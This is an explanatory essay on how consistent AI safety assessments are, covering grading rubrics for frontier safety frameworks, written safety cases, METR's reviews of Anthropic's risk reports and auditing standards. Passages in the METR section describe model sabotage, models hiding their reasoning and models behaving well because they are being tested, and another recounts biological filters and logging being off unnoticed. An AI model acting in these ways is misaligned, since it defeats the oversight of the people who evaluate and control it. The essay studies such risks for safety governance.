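Peer review could still work with few developers. Two teams could examine the same safeguard with the same access, write down their verdicts separately and then compare reasons. They would have to look at the same version of the model, since a developer can change a filter between visits. This wouldn't produce a reliable kappa, but it would show whether the teams differed over words, evidence or risk. The likely obstacle is that there are few qualified AI assessors, and many of them have worked together or for the developers.

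The Gujarat reforms also don't need hundreds of sites to work. Researchers needed 473 factories to measure the effect, but taking the choice of auditor away from the company removes the auditor's temptation to please it, however many companies there are. Illinois will require auditors to be independent but will let developers hire them, an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

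Re-checks like these would only partly work for AI. Engineers in Gujarat could take a second reading in the chimney and compare it with the first. An AI regulator could similarly check whether safeguards exist and operate by sending someone to re-examine a random sample of the auditor's findings, such as whether a filter really ran on the traffic it was supposed to cover. But no instrument measures whether a filter is good enough to stop a determined attacker. A second auditor who disagreed about that would only be adding another opinion, unless a law like Britain's safety-case rules had first made the developer set out its argument for both auditors to check.

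## Do published scoring criteria make assessments more consistent?

Two auditors may disagree about a safety framework only because they interpret "adequate" differently. A rubric, which is a published list of scoring criteria, gives both auditors the same narrower questions in place of whether the framework is good enough. For example, they judge whether it specifies who can stop a release, and whether it specifies which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. A rubric may have dozens of these items, and the total score is a weighted average of the item scores.

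Scoring each item separately ought to help, because a narrow question leaves less room for different readings, and a grader who is too harsh on one item may be too generous on another. But the total depends on someone's choice of items and weights as well as on the company. The scores published so far are useful for finding what a framework lacks but unreliable for ranking companies with similar scores.

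### Seven criteria and 21 indicators

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung found only one earlier source that proposed criteria for judging such frameworks. They added grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators to help graders apply seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
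| Robustness | Does it allow for surprises and failed safeguards? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | Will the staff follow it? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have the means and the independence? | Access to resources, autonomy |
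| Transparency | Can an outsider tell what the company has promised? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do outsiders check the framework and its use? | Expert review, implementation audits |

Grading a framework's credibility means deciding whether it would keep risk acceptable, which is the same question as whether it is adequate. Graders therefore face the same vague words, thin evidence and differing risk tolerances as before. The first indicator for robustness even refers to "adequate safety margins". The rubric does separate this hard question from easier ones, such as whether anybody is responsible for implementing the framework, so two graders can at least see where they differ. Alaga and colleagues expect that graders will often rely on subjective judgement, that their scores may be inconsistent, and that the middle grades will be especially hard to tell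 apart.

The three proposed uses of the rubric include surveys and audits. In a survey, independent experts each give their own grades. There should preferably be more than 20 experts, though it may be hard to find that many qualified people. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and interview staff.

The third option is a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements in rounds. The experts first grade the framework separately and write down their reasons. The organisers then send everyone the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons, and the experts discuss them at a workshop. Afterwards each expert can change their grades, and the organisers can repeat the process. An expert who missed an important clause will probably hear about it from someone who didn't. But Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the leading experts instead of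 the best arguments. Agreement after the workshop is therefore weak evidence that the rubric itself produces consistent grades, and organisers who want to test the rubric should publish the first-round grades too.

Alaga and colleagues advise against giving a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness wouldn't be praiseworthy even if it got an A for everything else. For anyone who needs a total, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) instead of adding them.

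Whether scores are averaged or multiplied can change which framework ranks higher. Suppose one framework scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for each of the other two groups, while a second scores 0.5 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.50, but the second has the higher product, 0.125 against 0.081. Graders could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which framework is better. The suggested formula also multiplies each group by a weight, but this doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every company's total by the same constant. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would need to raise its score to a higher power than the others.

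### SaferAI's 780 scores

Alaga and colleagues didn't grade any real frameworks, but SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has graded those of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (mostly with safeguards) and governance.

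Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 25% for a criterion that its framework addresses partially "with limited information" and 50% for one it addresses moderately "with decent information". Saying that the company "will" do something earns more than saying it "may consider" doing so. Each criterion also has a checklist, which leaves less room for interpretation, but graders still have to judge whether the information is limited or decent.

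One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three categories and another did governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The process was careful, but the reviewers started from a colleague's scores, so it doesn't measure how often two people would have chosen the same score independently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring "involves subjective judgment" and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies an item.

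The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the team deliberately measured the companies against what older industries do. A total of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has a third of its risks under control.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion, which they give as 51% in the abstract and 54% in the discussion. The difference comes from the risk analysis and evaluation category, where the best-of-peers score is 28% in one table and 39% in another. The higher figure is probably right. OpenAI alone scored 28% in that category, so the lower figure could be correct only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion that counted towards it. Either way, a company could score nearly three times the median by making only promises that some competitor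 has already made.

The scores describe documents that have since changed. For example, the team assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026 by a version that no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. SaferAI also helped one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The result may only mean that people who know the criteria write documents that meet them, but a regulator would probably want a different assessor to grade G42's framework.

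### How far a total can move

Suppose all 65 criteria had equal weights, and a second grader gave one company 50% instead of 25% on a quarter of them. The company's total would rise by 6.25 points (0.25 × 25). In SaferAI's ranking, only five points separate Meta in fourth place (21%) from NVIDIA in ninth (16%). Two careful graders who differed by one step on about 16 criteria could therefore place the same company five ranks apart.

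That assumes all the differences go in the same direction. If each were equally likely to go up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by √16 × 25/65, or about 1.5 points. This could still put Google DeepMind (20%) ahead of Meta, but it wouldn't move a company from fourth to ninth. A grader who is generous to every company would also leave the order roughly unchanged, though it would matter a lot if a regulator set a pass mark of, say, 20%. The ranking would change most if a grader were generous to some companies and strict with others, perhaps because she trusts one company's managers or likes the way its lawyers write.

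SaferAI's earlier scores give a rough idea of how much scores change in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, published a set of them in July 2025 in *Indicator Risk Governance*. Anthropic scored 25% for naming who is responsible for each risk and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 50% for both. These changes offset each other, and Anthropic's governance score rose only from 48% to 49%. The policy that Stelling and colleagues scored was already two months old in July, so SaferAI may have scored the same text differently twice, although the July scores could refer to an earlier version.

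Meta's scores didn't balance out as neatly. Its score for identifying risks fell from 33% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) to 23% in the later paper. Stelling and colleagues name only Google DeepMind and xAI as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so a new document probably didn't cause the drop. The graders may have changed their minds, or changed which documents or criteria counted. A ten-point drop in one of four equally weighted categories lowers the total by 2.5 points, more than twice the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

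### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its graders much more freedom. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence available up to 3 June on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Seven independent experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies in six domains, from current harms to whistleblower protection. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute then averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

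Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the report's text but a C in its table. The table seems to round down, since Anthropic gets a C+ there even though 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded a domain, and three of them had graded OpenAI one step higher in it, that would have been just about enough to raise its overall grade in the table to a C+.

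Readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert chose C, or that half chose A and half chose F. Confidentiality may help experts be frank about companies they deal with, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the experts.

The written comments do show some disagreement. When companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral had disclosed little about how they treat whistleblowers, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either. The experts also used their freedom to consider evidence beyond what a domain was supposed to cover. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have never published a safety framework, but both got a D− for safety frameworks rather than an F, partly because they have dedicated safety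 teams. Crediting those teams might be fair, but another panel could just as reasonably have given both companies an F for having no published framework.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind trade places

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, put Google DeepMind far ahead. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, an older review from before Google DeepMind had published a framework, also put it far ahead.

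| Scoring | What the graders considered | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks only | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks domain | Newer frameworks, under SaferAI's indicators | C− | C |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | All six domains | D+ | C |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Earlier company policies | 48% | 75% |

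Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group counted. They gave credit only for explicit commitments in the framework. Meta's framework contains concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and more detailed promises to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards. If so, the groups could agree about every fact and still rank the companies differently. That seems right for AI Lab Watch, but it can't fully explain the ranking in the institute's frameworks domain, where the panel used SaferAI's indicators and still put Google DeepMind ahead. However, the panel had newer documents and could choose its own weights, and the gap was only one step, so this isn't strong evidence of disagreement.

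The percentages also cannot be compared directly between assessors. Google DeepMind got 75% from the Leverhulme Centre and 20% from SaferAI, which mainly shows that SaferAI's list was more demanding.

Even within SaferAI's scoring, Meta's lead over Google DeepMind depends on the weights. Meta scored 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%. With equal weights, Meta leads by one percentage point. If treating risks counts twice as much as each other category, which is reasonable because safeguards are what stop an attack, Google DeepMind leads by 21.6% to 21.0%. Giving double weight to analysing risks instead would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic at the top.

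The weights inside the categories vary far more. In the risk identification scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, how well a company covered known risks accounted for 5% of its total score, while whether outsiders looking for unknown risks had the right expertise accounted for about 0.5%. Someone who worries most about unknown risks would want very different weights.

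Some comparisons hold under any category weights. OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven companies in all four categories, so reweighting the categories could not put any of those nine ahead of it. Someone could still object to the criteria themselves, or to SaferAI's decision to score only the frameworks. But it's fair to say that OpenAI promised more in writing than Cohere did, whereas a one-point lead is too small to justify calling Meta's framework better than Google DeepMind's.

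### What a high score leaves out

A rubric can also make graders agree by giving them an easier question. SaferAI's criteria measure whether a commitment is present, and Stelling and colleagues say the criteria don't measure its quality. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score well for promising outside audits even if it then chose auditors who lacked expertise or independence.

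Risk tolerance shows this most clearly. A framework earns credit under one criterion for clearly stating a tolerance, even if only by describing a scenario. A company that announced it would accept a 10% annual chance of an attack killing a million people could do well on this criterion. Two graders who disagree about acceptable risk could both give it a high score, because they don't have to judge whether the number is tolerable. The criterion is still useful because outsiders can't dispute a number that a company hasn't stated, and all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining their tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

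A company's framework can also differ from what the company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A careful company with a terse framework can also score worse than a careless company with a thorough one.

Companies may be tempted to write for the graders if scores are public. A developer could copy its competitors' best sentences and reach a score of 51% or 54% without any of its engineers changing what they do. This would be easiest in governance, where the best-of-peers score is 75%. Much of that score comes from committees, reporting lines and drills, which a company can describe without solving any technical problem. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in AI capability. One of their explanations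 is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

California's SB 53 makes this kind of copying riskier because it penalises broken promises. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, even when a public rubric marks them down for vagueness. Companies may respond by making precise promises about what is easy to do and staying vague about the rest.

Rubrics are probably most dependable for comparing two versions of the same document. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI said in February 2025 that it "would" do various things, and in August that it "may" do them. SaferAI lowered both companies' scores. Two graders might disagree about whether the original wording deserved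 25% or 50%, but they would probably agree that the new wording is a weaker commitment.

### Disputing a score

Stelling and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity mainly by publishing their reasons. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. If Google DeepMind thinks it deserved more than 10% on a criterion, it can look up the sentence the graders relied on and point to one they overlooked, which is much better than arguing about whether its framework is "weak". Readers who dislike the weights can also recalculate with their own.

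I think this is a good reply to the complaint that the scores are arbitrary. But being able to dispute a score doesn't make graders consistent. Another competent grader may read a clear explanation for a 25% and still prefer 50%. If a fine or a licence depended on the score, somebody would need the authority to choose between 25% and 50%, and they would have to use the same judgement that the rubric was supposed to reduce. Published reasons help most when the grader has missed something.

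The direct way to test whether a rubric makes graders consistent is to measure inter-rater agreement. Neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute reports this figure, and Alaga and colleagues had no grades to compare. Someone else may have run such a study, but the best-known scores were published without one. Such a study would not be expensive by the standards of this field. Two teams could independently score the same twelve documents, first with a single overall verdict and then with the rubric, and compare how much they disagreed each time.

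They would need to correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, because some criteria are very easy to score. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion about promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. They should also report agreement separately for criteria that still contain a word like "adequate". One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company uses an "adequate methodology" to search for unknown risks, including enough time and resources. Graders might disagree about that even if they agree about which committees a company has.

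## Does a written safety case make the judgement easier to check?

A rubric leaves the grader to work out whether a safeguard is good enough. A safety case gives that job to the developer, who must write out an argument that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each step, so that somebody else can look for any step that fails. This makes the judgement easier to check, but that helps only if a reviewer with enough time and access actually checks it. A manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser were all involved in the safety case for an RAF aircraft before it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, but none of them checked the argument properly.

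### What the developer has to write

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide them into four parts: an objective (the main claim), arguments, evidence and scope. The developer must also state the assumptions under which the argument holds.

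The main claim has to be about the outcome. "We tested the filter with the best available methods" isn't enough, because the filter might have done badly or the best methods might be poor. The developer has the burden of proof, since the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until she sees a convincing argument that it is safe. Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer, whereas in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI it usually helps the company.

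Suppose a developer relies on a filter to prevent biological misuse of its public chatbot. A very small safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| Part | What the developer writes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model adds at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack | The three steps below |
| Scope | This version of the model, in the public chatbot, with the filter on | Release plan |
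| Step 1 | About 10 groups a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack | Expert estimates |
| Step 2 (the one to challenge) | Each group has a 2% chance of getting the help it needs past the filter | 300 failed attempts by testers; account bans |
| Step 3 | Getting that help raises a group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000 | Laboratory trials; expert estimates |
| Assumptions | The filter sees all of the chatbot's traffic; real attackers are no more inventive than the testers | Server logs for the first, nothing for the second |

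Multiplying the three steps gives 10 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per year, well within the limit. A reviewer would probably challenge step 2, because 300 failures are weak evidence about a group that keeps trying and finds a trick the testers missed. If each group had a 50% chance, the yearly risk would be 1 in 200, five times the limit.

The layout also shows how wrong step 2 can be before the claim fails. With the other numbers fixed, the risk reaches 1 in 1,000 when each group's chance is 10%. Two reviewers who put that chance at 3% and 8% can both accept the claim, so they don't have to settle their disagreement. A third who puts it at 30% knows that she needs to argue about that estimate. But steps 1 and 3 are partly guesses too, and the limit is a choice about how much risk to tolerate.

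### "Reasonably practicable"

Many British safety cases must also show that the operator has reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The standard reading of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. The Board objected to the cost of shoring up all the roadways in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it. The owner could omit a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

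Suppose a second filter would halve the risk in the example, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people. The filter would prevent one expected death a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject a filter that cost £3 million a year. The *Edwards* test would probably require it, because £3 million isn't grossly more than £2 million. A developer could refuse to spend £500 million. At £20 million, two assessors could easily disagree, because Asquith didn't say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. It is also unclear how to count the work of vaccine researchers whom the filter would turn away.

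Under the test, a reviewer can still usefully ask the developer for a list of the precautions it rejected and its reasons. The first filter was already within the limit of 1 in 1,000, so a reviewer who checked only the limit would have had no reason to ask about a second.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech on safety cases that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

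The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then an aviation barrister, to find out why an RAF Nimrod had crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called their work "lamentable" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, and the people preparing its safety case largely assumed it was safe. They treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified", and the finished case didn't properly address the danger from fuel near the hot pipes. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

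The reviewers missed this mostly because they didn't check the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had let its customer believe the work was complete, and that QinetiQ had approved it without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's project team had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and it later closed the outstanding hazards on poor grounds. Someone who had read the reports would probably have noticed that the work on most of the hazards was unfinished, so the failure didn't depend on a subtle difference of opinion about risk.

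Haddon-Cave called this culture "paper safety". One of his remedies, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, was to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". This is good advice, but hard to follow for a complicated system. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are low, is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A much shorter version would be easier to read, but might leave out detail that a reviewer needs to find a mistake.

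### Why safety cases might suit frontier AI

Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older approach, in which companies followed detailed design rules, and safety cases then spread. Critics thought the rules didn't encourage companies to examine their whole system for danger. Buhl and colleagues think the problem is worse for frontier AI, because nobody knows which precise precautions would make a model safe, and any rule written today could be obsolete before a regulator can change it.

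They also argue that it makes sense for developers to propose and defend the safeguards, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. They add that a regulator would have time to study each case properly because there are only a few frontier developers, that those companies can afford the paperwork, and that the extra cost is easier to justify if the stakes are as high as many researchers fear.

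A safety case would also fill a gap in the American state laws, which mostly cover whether a developer followed its own framework. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer also explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable, including why it set its capability thresholds where it did. In their sketch of such a case, a developer commits to keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. No feasible number of tests could demonstrate a figure that small, so the case would have to rest mostly on argument.

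Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules are usually public and easy to apply evenly, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a regulator has to judge it. They warn that a weak case might get past a lenient reviewer, and that a regulator who depends on developers for its understanding of safety may come to think like them. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that is weak evidence, since some of the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case presumably thought so too.

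### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to safety cases in form, and METR, the nonprofit that had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol, has publicly reviewed several of them. The first was a pilot about sabotage, which means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's models of summer 2025.

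METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on much better access than an ordinary reader has. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and samples of test data, and answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR also listed assumptions that its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. To check Anthropic's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one such interview before publication.

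The checklist proved useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real motives out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR divided the report into 16 claims and agreed with 14. It mostly agreed with the other two, that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought Anthropic was too confident in dismissing the possibility that the model behaved well in tests partly because it was being tested. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the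 others before publication, so anyone who reads only the final documents will underestimate how many problems METR found.

METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

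That last argument resembles the one about the Nimrod's thirty years in the air, although METR used it much more cautiously. If a model had a dramatic ability that everyone had overlooked, many users would have had the chance to find it, so a few weeks without incident are decent evidence that it has none, but poor evidence about a rare disaster or about a model that would misbehave only when it had a lot to gain.

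#### The survey of 16 employees

METR was most critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about models automating research, and accepted its conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey's crucial question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low, but an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

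Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask the employees who had given the reassuring answer. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure in a private conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that anyone had put strong pressure on these five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that a model could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and that this might be dangerous too. It recorded its agreement with this step as "uncertain", though it agreed with the preceding claim and the overall conclusion. Outsiders can therefore see which part of the argument needs strengthening, which would have been much harder if METR had published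 only a verdict.

After the review, METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the report's wording, one about the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR removed both issues from an updated version of its review. It still judged the evidence inadequate, because rewording the report couldn't fix the survey's flaws.

#### What the reviews didn't cover

METR reviewed the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for its contractors' 133 million exchanges. According to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the February report came out while the filters were still off and didn't include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

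A reviewer of the biological section might well have missed the gap too. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the contractors' conversations didn't show up in any monitoring system. In the small safety case above, the developer cites server logs to show that the filter checks all the traffic. Anthropic's logs could have appeared to show the same thing, because they left out the unfiltered conversations. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to compare the logs with a count of all conversations from an independent source.

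In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that section in October. According to a heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR has now criticized the reasoning but accepted the conclusion in each of its reviews. Anthropic's conclusions may have been right, or reviewers who start from a developer's argument may tend to repair it instead of looking for a different answer. There have been too few reviews to tell which is true.

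METR later tried building its own account from the evidence. It spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research and published the results in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different things and different months. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's own policy.

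Outsiders can't fully check that assessment, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His second reason is serious, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but still doesn't let people follow the full argument.

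### Who can demand a review, and when

The safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and made Risk Reports a central part of the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, may ask for an external review of a report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust hadn't done so as of the August report. METR's reviews were pilots that METR arranged with Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review. It didn't veto or redact anything, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, none of which had the right to approve it.

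All of these reviews began after Anthropic had released the models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a much earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. An earlier check makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

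*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes the proposed procedure. The team that wants to train the model writes the case. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the case. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

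By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Three or four people with a veto are harder to persuade than one. But they all work for OpenAI and read the same document, so they may all miss something the author left out. Nobody outside the company can reject the case.

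### Authors who want a particular answer

The main objection to safety cases is that the author usually knows which conclusion is wanted. A team that has spent months on a model hopes to continue, and will find it easier to think of evidence that the model is safe than evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and one of the critics Buhl and colleagues cite, has long warned about this bias, which needn't involve dishonesty. In its survey, Anthropic asked employees about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR thought this wording might nudge them towards understating what the model could do.

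OpenAI's dissent report responds directly to this by making somebody responsible for attacking the argument. It is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and nobody appears to have published a trial comparing safety cases with and without an assigned challenger. The nearest evidence is encouraging. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistaken answer about its own training, and King County's food inspectors recorded more violations after peer review. But METR doesn't work for Anthropic, and the inspectors had no stake in the restaurants. A challenger who depends on the training team's goodwill may be less critical than they were.

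Another remedy is to publish doubts about the safety case alongside it. Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the August report was. The model rated the report as mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This helps readers, but including the incident would have helped them more. A developer's own model is also a questionable critic of a report on whether that developer's models can be trusted.

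Authors could also state their confidence in numbers. In its first review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk of sabotage was "low" and in the detailed assessment that it was "very low". It probably meant the same thing both times, yet when Anthropic changed its label from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it was announcing that a risk had grown. Numbers would show whether a reviewer and a developer agreed, but not whether either was right, because catastrophes are too rare to check the estimates against. METR suggested testing part of this judgement by having Anthropic predict how well its next models will perform before it tests them. A company that was often surprised by its own models would struggle to defend a confident safety case for the next one.

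## Who should audit the developers, and who checks the auditors?

METR could question Anthropic's staff and get mistakes in the company's risk reports corrected, but only because Anthropic had agreed to give it access. An audit makes that kind of scrutiny more formal. Unlike people who score safety frameworks, who mostly read public documents, an auditor sees internal records, follows a procedure that both sides know in advance, and signs a conclusion that others can hold her to.

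This should make it much easier to establish what a developer really does. But auditors may still disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and an auditor hired by the developer may not tell it things it doesn't want to hear.

### What accountants need before they sign

Accountants sign opinions about many things besides financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions or its computer security. The international standards for this work allow an accountant to take a job only if she has "suitable criteria" to judge against, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results from them in similar circumstances, so accountants are supposed to consider inter-rater agreement before they start.

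The promise "We will deploy adequate filters" fails that condition, while "We will block 95% of the requests in this test set" meets it. The second promise might still be incomplete, since the test set may leave out the attacks that matter most. An accountant who followed the standards strictly would refuse to sign an opinion on the first until somebody, probably the developer, had defined "adequate" in writing.

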